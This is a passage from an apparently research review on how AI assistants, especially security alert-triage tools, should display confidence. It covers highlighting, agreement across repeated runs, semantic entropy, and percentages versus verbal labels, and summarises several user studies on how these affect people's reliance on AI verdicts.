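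Sixteen of the 18 participants used the ranking, scores or highlights to decide where to look first, and 13 said that the marks drew attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. One participant admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third spent extra time on the unmarked parts in case the system had missed something.

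### What happens to unmarked text

These comments raise the main objection to highlighting, which is that marks on part of an answer may lead people to treat the rest as verified. *SpanUQ* warns of exactly this. Whether it outweighs the benefit depends on how many errors the marks cover and how much checking they displace. Let $r$ be the share of errors that fall in marked text, $m$ the chance that a user checks a marked error, $u$ the chance that they check an unmarked one, and $c$ the chance that they would check any given error without marks. People check more errors with marks than without them when

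$$r\,m + (1-r)\,u > c$$

Suppose an analyst would check 30% of errors without marks, but 80% of marked errors and 10% of unmarked ones with marks. Marks then help if they cover more than about 29% of the errors. If people check unmarked text as much as before, marks can't reduce total checking unless people check marked text less. The main danger is therefore that marks reduce checking of unmarked errors by more than they increase checking of marked ones.

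The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people pay less attention to unmarked text. In interviews, several programmers took the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". But the edit highlights seem to have increased edits to the marked tokens without reducing edits elsewhere. With these highlights, programmers kept 87% of the unmarked tokens, compared with 79% of all tokens when nothing was marked. The difference is significant, but the 79% includes tokens that the edit method would have marked, which people often changed anyway. The published rates imply that the method marked about 23% of the tokens, and that programmers without highlights also kept roughly 87% of the others.

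In the car experiment, people checked mostly correct answers slightly more when they saw colours, and the group with green marks did about as well as the group with only red ones. But Spatharioti and colleagues did not test how people respond to an error marked in green, where false reassurance would do the most harm. The medical experiment is more worrying, because people who saw shaded words agreed with wrong answers more often, although they didn't open significantly fewer links or run fewer searches. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret this as local reassurance, meaning that shading a few words may make the whole answer seem more acceptable, but they did not test this explanation directly.

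Developers can reduce the risk by making clear what unmarked text means. *SpanUQ* advises against any visual style that implies someone has verified unflagged text. That would rule out using green to mark a high token probability. A triage tool could tick only the claims that software has matched to a log entry, shade doubtful claims and leave the rest plain, with a legend explaining that plain text is unchecked.

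Errors of omission need a different treatment because there are no words to highlight. In the task with the extra "0", deleting the highlighted character made the code pass the tests, but it still failed to handle one case. Three of the nine programmers with edit highlights and two of the eleven without highlights submitted it in that state. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake, though the programmers who made it with highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest notes in the margin where something may be missing. In triage, this could be an empty row labelled "login records: not retrieved", placed among the evidence the tool found.

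## The case for showing how consistent the recommendations are

A calibrated number, a well-defined phrase and a shaded word all depend on a good estimate of confidence. Showing how consistent the recommendations are does not. Suppose a team runs its triage tool ten times on the server alert and gets "true positive" six times and "false positive" four times. The alert can't be both, so the team knows that at least four of the ten verdicts are wrong, even without any record of past outcomes. An analyst who sees the conflicting verdicts side by side can conclude without statistics that the tool is unreliable on this alert.

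Consistency does not show that a tool is right, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. The argument is therefore strong for showing analysts when verdicts conflict, but weaker for reassuring them when verdicts match.

### Four kinds of consistency

| Items compared | Example of a conflict | Does a security analyst see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements within one answer | The verdict is "false positive", but the explanation describes a stolen password | Yes, by reading the explanation |
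| Repeated answers to one question | "True positive" on one run and "false positive" on the next | Rarely, because tools usually show one verdict per alert |
| Verdicts on similar cases | Two alerts with the same evidence get different verdicts | Yes, but only by remembering earlier alerts |
| Verdicts from different tools | The triage agent closes an email alert that the mail filter marked as malicious | Only where the tools cover the same events |

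Analysts see a tool's verdicts on similar cases all day, but a run of identical verdicts is poor evidence that the latest one is correct. If the same scheduled backup triggers five alerts and the tool labels each a true positive, it has probably repeated the same mistake. Conflicting verdicts on near-identical alerts are more informative, and an interface could reveal them by listing the verdicts on the most similar earlier alerts beside the new one.

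### From repeated answers to an uncertainty estimate

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A developer can therefore measure consistency by running the prompt many times. When the tool chooses from a fixed set of verdicts, consistency is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, which is 0.6 for the server alert.

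Free text needs another step, because ten explanations will rarely match word for word. Software first sorts them into groups with the same meaning, typically by having a language model check whether each of two answers implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Researchers call the result semantic entropy. Suppose six of ten explanations describe data theft in various words, three describe a new backup service and one describes a misconfigured program. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Without grouping, ten differently worded accounts of the same theft would also get 2.30. Grouping therefore avoids a weakness of token probabilities, since a model's choice between "a large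 amount" and "a significant amount" no longer counts as doubt.

The developer still has to decide what counts as the same meaning. "Theft by malware" and "theft by an employee" belong together if the analyst only has to decide whether to investigate, but not if the analyst has to decide whom to call.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested how well agreement predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put difficult science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, 50 times per question. Majority answers were more often correct when agreement was higher, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three on the science questions. At least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those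 cases.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but a smaller check on newer Anthropic models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 science questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. The error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was less consistent, was 20%. These questions are hard even for specialists, so the error rates may not carry over to routine alerts.

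Agreement may still be as good a signal as the alternatives. On 50 of the science questions, its correlation with correctness was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence, although the sample was too small to establish a difference. Measuring agreement also doesn't require 50 runs per question. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a consensus emerged, which took about 20 answers on average and produced no more errors.

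### What agreement is worth

Suppose three tools each give the right verdict on 80% of alerts. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.512}{0.512 + 0.008} \approx 98.5\%$$

If the tools always make the same errors, they agree on every alert and are right 80% of the time, so the second and third tools add no information.

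Real tools probably fall somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the share of alerts on which one common cause, such as a misleading log entry, gives all three tools the same verdict, and suppose their errors are independent on the rest. The chance that a unanimous verdict is right is then

$$\frac{0.8s + 0.512(1-s)}{0.8s + 0.512(1-s) + 0.2s + 0.008(1-s)}$$

| Alerts with a common cause ($s$) | Alerts on which all three tools agree | Chance that the agreed verdict is right |
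|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 95.2% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

Even a small overlap between tools makes their agreement much weaker evidence. A team that closes alerts only above 98% confidence could act on unanimous verdicts from independent tools, but not from tools whose verdicts have a common cause on one alert in ten. Overlap also makes tools agree more often, even as their agreement becomes less informative. If a SOC knows its tools are each right about 80% of the time and finds that they agree on three-quarters of alerts, it can infer that they share errors.

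Security tools can make the same errors if they read the same logs, use the same lists of hostile addresses or run on similar language models. Buying tools from different companies may not prevent this. Ding found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and on 10 of them the two models chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picked each wrong option, chance would have produced about five matches. A few of these questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they were.

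*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of six models in clinical decision support, suggests that it is difficult to tell real confirmation from coincidence by comparing models' reasons as well as their verdicts. Pairs of models gave the same answer about 81% of the time, but on average only about 9% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Different reasons could mean that the models reached the answer independently, which would strengthen the case for it, or they could be justifications that had little to do with how either model reached its answer. The study also found that the more consistently a model answered, the less faithfully its explanations tended to reflect its reasoning, so a model may answer consistently because it takes the same shortcut each time.

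### How people react to a contradiction

Users can spot a contradiction within one answer without extra runs or tools. In a preliminary study for *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One noticed that ChatGPT had given two dates for Tesla's first car, asked about it over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

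In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people guess wrong, so participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
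| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer with both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Only sources both increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with incorrect ones. They also let people check whether the AI's answer is consistent with outside information, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

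The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the difference might reflect the three questions where they occurred. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, removed this doubt by writing consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers. Their 604 participants agreed with 85.2% of the consistent answers and 62.3% of the contradictory ones. The analysis estimated a single effect for right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't show whether contradictions helped people tell them apart. If contradictions make people equally wary of both, they help only when they appear mostly in wrong answers, as with hedges. In the earlier experiment, they appeared only in explanations for wrong answers.

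Some participants in the second experiment first watched a five-minute video that presented language models as machines. The video did not change their overall reliance, but it made them more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers. A short introduction like this might help new analysts, although nobody has tested it on them.

### Showing several answers at once

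An interface could also show several answers to the same question together. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 university participants GPT-4 output in three formats: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The format had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it measured attitudes, not reliance.

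In interviews, one participant who saw conflicting answers concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", but another thought the variety showed how knowledgeable it was. The answers to one question also show that a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. The question was a riddle about which of three people has an elder brother. In a set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family and so cannot have one. Five of those eight then stated that her brother must be younger, so a reader looking for contradictions could have found the mistake.

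In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) measured whether people changed their answers after reading an AI's. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages that each named either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany. The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer, among those whose first answer differed from it or from the majority of its passages.

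| Passages shown | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | Adopted the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When nothing contradicted the AI's wrong answer, 1 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer kept it. When one of three passages contradicted the AI's answer, 5 of 16 did. But a contradicting passage also led 11 of 38 people to miss the right answer when the other two passages gave it. Disagreement between passages made people more cautious by about the same amount whichever side was right, so it is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a guide to the answer.

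Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability and improved their scores on questions about the passages' content. The improvement was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Lee and colleagues then simulated AI systems of different accuracy and found that two passages helped comprehension at every accuracy level, while three did not.

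The limited time available in triage also favours showing a pair of conflicting explanations over a long list. At 15 seconds per explanation, reading ten for each of 400 alerts would take almost 17 hours. A tool could run ten times in the background and add a second explanation only when the runs conflict. If that happened on 40 of the 400 alerts, the extra reading would take ten minutes.

A bare count such as "8 of 10 runs agree" would save even more time, but analysts might read it as an 80% chance of being right. On the science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answers were right only 52% of the time when at least 8 of 10 runs agreed. A message such as "Two of ten runs concluded that this was a backup" is safer because it gives the analyst a specific explanation to check.

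### The effect of repetition

Critics object that people stop checking when a tool keeps giving the same verdict, whether or not it is right. A tool that labelled every alert a false positive would be perfectly consistent but useless. The think-aloud participants in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* said they felt more confident partly because they had seen the same answer several times. One participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google".

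The experiment on Nobel laureates suggests that hiding repeated answers would not protect people, because a single passage persuaded nearly everyone and further matching passages added little. This argument doesn't apply to runs of identical verdicts on different alerts, which build up over weeks. But those runs occur in any tool, whether or not it shows how consistent its answers are, and showing when the tool's answers to an alert conflict interrupts them.

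A designer who accepts the objection can therefore show only conflicts, not agreement. This is only a partial remedy, because analysts may come to assume that a verdict without a warning is safe, much as some programmers treated unhighlighted code as correct.

Teams can also make consistency a stricter test by changing the order of the input between runs. Ding shuffled the answer options in 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across three orders on 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%, so some of the apparent consistency had come from the options' positions in the list. A triage tool could similarly reorder the log entries before each run. Verdicts that stay the same after reordering deserve more weight than verdicts from identical runs, although a forged log entry would mislead the tool in every run.

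Rearrangement can't remove shared errors, so some agreed verdicts still need checking. If a common cause determines all three tools' verdicts on a quarter of alerts, the tools agree on 640 of every 1,000 alerts, and 56 of those verdicts are wrong. An analyst who investigates only the 360 conflicts will miss all 56. Investigating a random tenth of the agreed verdicts would uncover five or six of them on average.

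## Whether probabilities change reliance more than implicit cues do

Numbers, hedges, colours and conflicting verdicts have each changed what people did in at least one experiment. Most of these experiments compared one kind of signal with no signal, and the tasks, participants and AI accuracy varied between them, so the results don't show which kind has the largest effect.

Few researchers have directly compared ways of expressing confidence. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty. They averaged 151 participants, and each varied confidence in a different way. An earlier review, *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), left the best way to display confidence to future research. The existing direct comparisons involve AI assistance, intelligence advice and a lottery.

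### What a fair comparison needs

A form of confidence signal can change reliance by raising or lowering acceptance of the tool's verdicts overall, or by widening the difference between how people treat confident and doubtful verdicts. Suppose analysts accept 70% of verdicts when the tool shows no confidence level, and that the tool has two equally common confidence levels, 90% and 60%.

| Display | Accepted at 90% confidence | Accepted at 60% confidence | Accepted overall |
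|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Percentages | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Green and red tags | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Percentages and tags both move overall acceptance by five points, but the gap in acceptance between the two confidence levels is 40 points with percentages and 10 with tags. That gap shows whether analysts are checking mainly the doubtful verdicts. An experiment that recorded only average acceptance would miss it and find the two displays equally strong.

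The implicit cue and the explicit probability also have to describe the same quantity. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. A tool might give the same 10% chance of attack because 1,000 of 10,000 similar alerts were attacks, or because it has no information about the alert except that one in ten alerts is an attack. An experiment that showed one group "10% chance of attack" and another "low confidence" would vary the quantity as well as the form.

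Even when a word and a number are meant to convey the same probability, readers may take the word to mean a different number from the one the experimenter intended. A product team may not mind, because people will also misread the word in practice. But a researcher who wants to know whether the form itself matters has to separate its effect from that of the misreading. The same applies to any other difference between the displays, such as their size, the reasons they give or the estimate behind them. For example, Villavicencio and colleagues compared shading on single words with one score for the whole answer, and each display used its own estimate.

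An experiment also needs to include a group that sees no signal and to measure people's decisions. Without that group, it can show that two forms of signal differ but not whether either one changed reliance. Ratings of a tool can't stand in for decisions because the two may not match, as in Cau and Spano's loan study. The skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues met both requirements, but every signal it tested was a number.

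### Percentages, labels and sentences in one experiment

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest direct comparison in *When Should I Trust This?* They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily, and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence.

The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. An analyst who reads "85%" beside the server alert as the probability that the answer is correct has a reason to consider checking it, while one who thinks the system has already checked has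 a reason not to.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. They thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a complex or risky one. They also considered a confident wrong answer much worse than a hesitant right one.

In the survey that followed, 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly reported how they check its answers. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. People mostly searched online or read the sources the AI had given. This suggests that few people will look for a confidence estimate that the interface doesn't show.

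For the experiment, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults and showed each of them one screenshot of a chatbot conversation, for at least 30 seconds. The question concerned the care of a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Below the answer, participants saw one of the following:

- nothing
- a label of high or low confidence
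- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons, with a sentence in the answer that expressed high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

High and low confidence appeared on both right and wrong answers, so the signals did not help participants spot errors. They rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

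The table lists the statistically significant differences between forms, measured before participants learned the truth. It gives their size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| Rating | Significant differences between forms | Size (*d*) | Variation explained by form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | None | – | 0.2% |
| Enough information to judge the answer | Sources with sentence above bubble | 0.14 | 0.2% |
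| Trust | Label above percentage | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| | Sources above percentage | 0.16 | |
| Overall impression | Label above bubble | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| | Sources above bubble | 0.20 | |
| | Sources above percentage | 0.18 | |

These effects are small. A *d* of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen person from the label group would rate their trust higher than a randomly chosen person from the percentage group about 54% of the time. None of the significant differences involved the group that saw no indicator, so the experiment doesn't show that any form of indicator raised or lowered trust compared with showing none.

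The comparison of the label with the bubble best isolates the effect of an implicit cue, because the two gave the same information and differed only in prominence. The bubble left people with a slightly worse impression of the chatbot but had no significant effect on trust.

People who saw high confidence rated the answer as more accurate than people who saw low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62). This 0.15-point gap was about as large as the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, which suggests that participants noticed few of the mistakes. The effect of confidence did not differ significantly between forms of the signal, but the experiment could have missed a sizable difference. Each combination of form and confidence level had roughly 500 people, and ratings typically varied by about 0.9 points from person to person. By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect a difference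 between two forms only if their gaps differed by more than about 0.2 points. That is larger than the average gap, so percentages could have had twice the effect of labels without the experiment showing it.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between forms disappeared. Correctness then explained about 49% of the variation in trust, with a *d* of 1.94. The level of confidence still had a small effect: averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that an overconfident wrong answer reduces trust more than an underconfident right one, and that cautious displays may therefore be safer.

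Participants only rated a screenshot. They saw a single conversation, made no decision and had nothing to gain from checking, so the experiment measured first impressions rather than reliance. The sentence condition also combined the wording with source icons, and its low-confidence versions often told readers to double-check, so its results can't be attributed to the wording alone.

### Decisions with AI advice

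*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 104 people, about half of them students, answered customer emails for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, participants picked one of eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked by how likely each was to fit. One group saw a decimal score for each reply and the other saw a traffic light. Both groups had the same emails and ranking, and the researchers told everyone that the top reply was right 80% of the time. The top reply was wrong for two of the ten emails, and both times the right reply was ranked second.

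Overall, the decimal group chose the right reply 92% of the time and the traffic-light group 91%. The groups differed significantly on three emails, and Markus and colleagues describe the displays for two of them.

| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
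| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Yellow must have started somewhere between 0.24 and 0.43, so the traffic lights exaggerated the difference between the replies to the sixth email and hid the difference for the ninth. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light misled people on the sixth email. On the ninth, both replies had yellow lights, so people had to compare the texts, while the decimals gave one reply a higher score. That reply was wrong, and 18 of the 53 people who saw decimals chose a wrong reply. Following the higher score was still reasonable, and this one email doesn't show that it is a bad habit, because a reply with an accurate score of 0.57 is right more often than one with 0.43.

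The explanation for the sixth email depends on which two emails the AI got wrong, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its discussion first lists the fourth and ninth emails as the AI's errors, but then explains the results as if the errors were the sixth and ninth, and treats the difference on the fourth as unexplained. If the AI was right on the sixth email, the yellow light was on the correct reply and the red light was on a wrong one, so the red light can't have misled anyone. Under either reading, the decimal group did better on one of the AI's errors and the traffic-light group did better on the other, because the decimal group did better on both the sixth email and the fourth (51 of 53 against 41 of 51 on the fourth).

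The experiment had no group that saw the ranking without a signal. Because a reply's position in a list is itself an implicit cue, people might have chosen just as well from the order alone. Markus and colleagues also showed the emails in a fixed sequence, with uncertain recommendations always on the same ones, so the difficulty of particular emails may explain some of the differences.

Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025), in *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, gave 441 non-experts a difficult task with advice from a classification algorithm. Some participants saw a numerical measure of the algorithm's certainty, some saw a verbal explanation like those a language model writes, and some saw both. The numbers helped people identify uncertain cases and errors, but people followed the advice much less than the stated certainty justified. Verbal explanations increased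 reliance, including overreliance. Showing both also increased reliance, and further increased blind trust.

In this experiment, explanations changed reliance more than probabilities did, and partly in the wrong direction. However, the explanations gave reasons as well as a degree of confidence, so they carried different information from the probabilities. The display that combined the two is still the most relevant to triage, because Google's and CrowdStrike's tools pair a level or score with a written explanation.

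### Words and numbers in human advice

Before language models were common, researchers compared words and numbers in advice from people. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested a common worry in intelligence work that putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is and so encourages officials to act on it.

Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Each proposal came with analysts' estimates, such as the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location. One group read the estimates in the seven official likelihood terms used by US intelligence agencies, and the other read percentages. Participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7. The main sample was 208 national security officials,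 most of them military officers. A second sample of 199 officials, from another military education programme, saw only a version of the hostage rescue with middling odds.

| Sample | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when estimates were numerical |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 |
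| 1,458 online workers | All | −0.45 |

Numerical probabilities did not consistently raise support for acting, and they lowered it by most of a point in the scenario that both groups of officials saw. In the second sample, they raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Both effects in that sample had a *d* of nearly 0.5, several times as large as the differences between forms in the chatbot experiment. The effect was weaker across the full set of scenarios, where the main sample of officials showed no significant difference. There was no group without estimates, and participants rated proposals rather than making real decisions.

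Part of the effect probably arose because the words and numbers meant different things to readers. Friedman and colleagues chose the percentages from the official ranges, so "likely" became 65%. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% would think the odds were better when given the word than when given the number, and so would be more supportive of acting. This is plausible because most interpretations by readers without guidance in Wintle's experiment fell outside the official ranges.

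In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tried to remove this problem. They gave 200 people in the UK a series of lottery tickets worth either £2 or nothing. Each ticket showed its chance of winning either as a number, such as 75%, or as the corresponding phrase from the UN climate panel's reports, such as "likely". Participants named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. The computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was above that price, so people did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them. A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth £1.50 on average.

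People valued tickets with medium and high chances less when the chance was given in words than in numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes also asked those who saw phrases what number they took each phrase to mean, and the difference remained among people whose number matched the one shown to the other group. They attribute the difference to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over vague ones. On this account, people are more cautious with a phrase even when they understand it correctly, because they can't be sure that they have.

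One weakness of the comparison is that Bodenberger and Thommes kept only the people who read the phrases as intended, so the two groups were no longer random halves of the same sample. The remaining phrase readers may have been better with numbers than average. The researchers measured numeracy, age, gender and response time to allow for such differences, but they couldn't allow for traits they didn't measure.

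Numbers made people less willing to act in the intelligence scenarios but led them to value lottery tickets more highly. One possible reason is that "likely" stood for 65% in the intelligence scenarios and 75% in the lottery. If readers typically take the word to mean about 70%, the number would seem lower than the word in the first case and higher in the second. This can't explain the lottery result among people who read the phrases as intended, but it shows how the number an experimenter matches to a phrase can determine which form seems to increase reliance.

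### What a decisive comparison would hold equal

| Study | Forms compared | Held the same | Group without a signal | What was recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Percentage, label, bubble, sources, sources with sentence | The question and most of the answer | Yes | Ratings of a screenshot |
| Markus and colleagues | Decimal, traffic light | Emails, ranking and claimed accuracy | No | Choice of reply |
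| Papenkordt and colleagues | Certainty score, explanation, both | The task, but not the information given | Apparently | Reliance on the advice |
| Friedman and colleagues | Official terms, percentages | The scenario | No | Ratings of support |
| Bodenberger and Thommes | Phrases, percentages | The prize and, for matched readers, the meaning | No | Selling price, for real money |

None of these experiments meets every requirement, and together they do not show that probabilities change reliance more than implicit cues do. The experiment that compared the most forms found only a small effect of form, and it measured only impressions. Effects were larger when the words carried extra information, as the explanations did, or may have meant something different from the numbers. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that numbers and words are not interchangeable even when they describe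 the same estimate.

A decisive comparison for triage would give every participant the same alerts, verdicts and underlying estimates. One group would see only the verdict, and the others would also see the estimate as a percentage, a phrase or a colour, in the same place on the screen and at a similar size. No group would get reasons or sources that the others lacked. The researchers would first ask similar people what number each phrase and colour suggests, and set the percentages to match. They would ask the participants the same question at the end to check how well the percentages matched.

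Participants would judge each alert as "attack" or "not an attack" before seeing the tool's verdict, then accept, check or override that verdict. Asking them for a percentage instead could affect the behaviour under study, because Friedman and colleagues found that using numbers to estimate probabilities made people more overconfident, especially those who were less accurate.

The experiment would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, each group needs about $16/d^2$ people. The difference in trust ratings between labels and percentages was *d* = 0.13, which would require about 950 people per group. Groups of 52, like those in the customer email experiment, can reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.55. Fewer people would be needed if each person judged many alerts, some with high confidence and some with low, because the researchers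 could compare the same person's responses to doubtful and confident verdicts. But each person should see only one form, since someone who saw "likely" on one alert and "75%" on the next might translate between them.

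## Whether the signal marks the recommendations that are wrong

A percentage, phrase or colour can help an analyst find errors only if the estimate behind it tends to be lower when the recommendation is wrong, so even a decisive comparison of forms would be incomplete. On this view, the form of a confidence signal matters less than which recommendations it marks as doubtful. Two experiments tested this idea by keeping the form fixed and changing which recommendations carried the signal, one with labels and the other with hedges.

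### Labels that match and labels that mislead

In a logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, 184 people saw each AI suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The label matched the suggestion on eight of the 20 puzzles (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one), was misleading on seven, and was medium on the other five. Compared with people's first answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was misleading.

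The odds show how people went wrong. The last column converts them into percentages, reading each as a simple ratio.

| AI's suggestion | Label | Mistake | Odds of the mistake | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Low (matches) | Giving up a right first answer | 0.14 | 12% |
| Wrong | High (misleads) | Giving up a right first answer | 0.46 | 32% |
| Right | High (matches) | Keeping a wrong first answer | 0.54 | 35% |
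| Right | Low (misleads) | Keeping a wrong first answer | 6.29 | 86% |

People followed suggestions labeled high and resisted those labeled low, whether or not the suggestion was right. By a rough calculation, this is enough to explain the accuracy figures. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. If the other 74% of answers start out wrong, a right suggestion raises accuracy by about 48 points with a high label and 10 with a low one. A wrong suggestion can do harm only where the initial answer was right, so it lowers accuracy by about 8 points with a high label and 3 with a low one. With equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, accuracy rises by about 22 points when the labels match correctness and 1 point when they mislead, close to the reported 20 and 2.

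By this calculation, low-confidence labels on right answers did much more damage than high-confidence labels on wrong ones, because people were bad at the task on their own. If users were skilled enough to be right alone on 74% of cases, and the same odds held, the two kinds of misleading label would do about the same damage.

The experiment's design limits what it shows about real tools. Fregosi and colleagues scripted the AI to be right on exactly half of the puzzles, and its labels were misleading almost as often as they were accurate, so a participant who noticed had good reason to ignore them. Because every participant saw labels, the experiment can't show whether misleading labels were worse than none. No participant saw a number, and the researchers leave mixed displays to future work. Each puzzle had the same label for everyone, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles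 themselves.

Participants rated the AI's usefulness on each puzzle from 1 to 4. The ratings depended more on whether the confidence label was high or low (2.48 against 1.87) than on whether it matched (2.21 against 2.09). A team that asked analysts which signal they found useful could therefore end up choosing the one that expressed the most confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI look more confident than it is can improve people's accuracy. The two results are compatible because exaggerated confidence can lead people who reject too many correct suggestions to accept more of them. It lowers accuracy only when the AI is wrong often enough, or the person is right often enough, to outweigh that gain.

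### Hedges on the errors and hedges elsewhere

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley ran a similar test with sentences in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see the AI's board, so they must rely on its messages to judge whether it understood. In the recordings used for the experiment, the AI picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

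Each of 210 people read these conversations up to one of the AI's messages. They then chose to proceed, tell the AI to change its move, ask it to explain, or give it a clearer instruction. The table counts only "proceed" as acceptance.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
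| The same, with hedges placed by the researchers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
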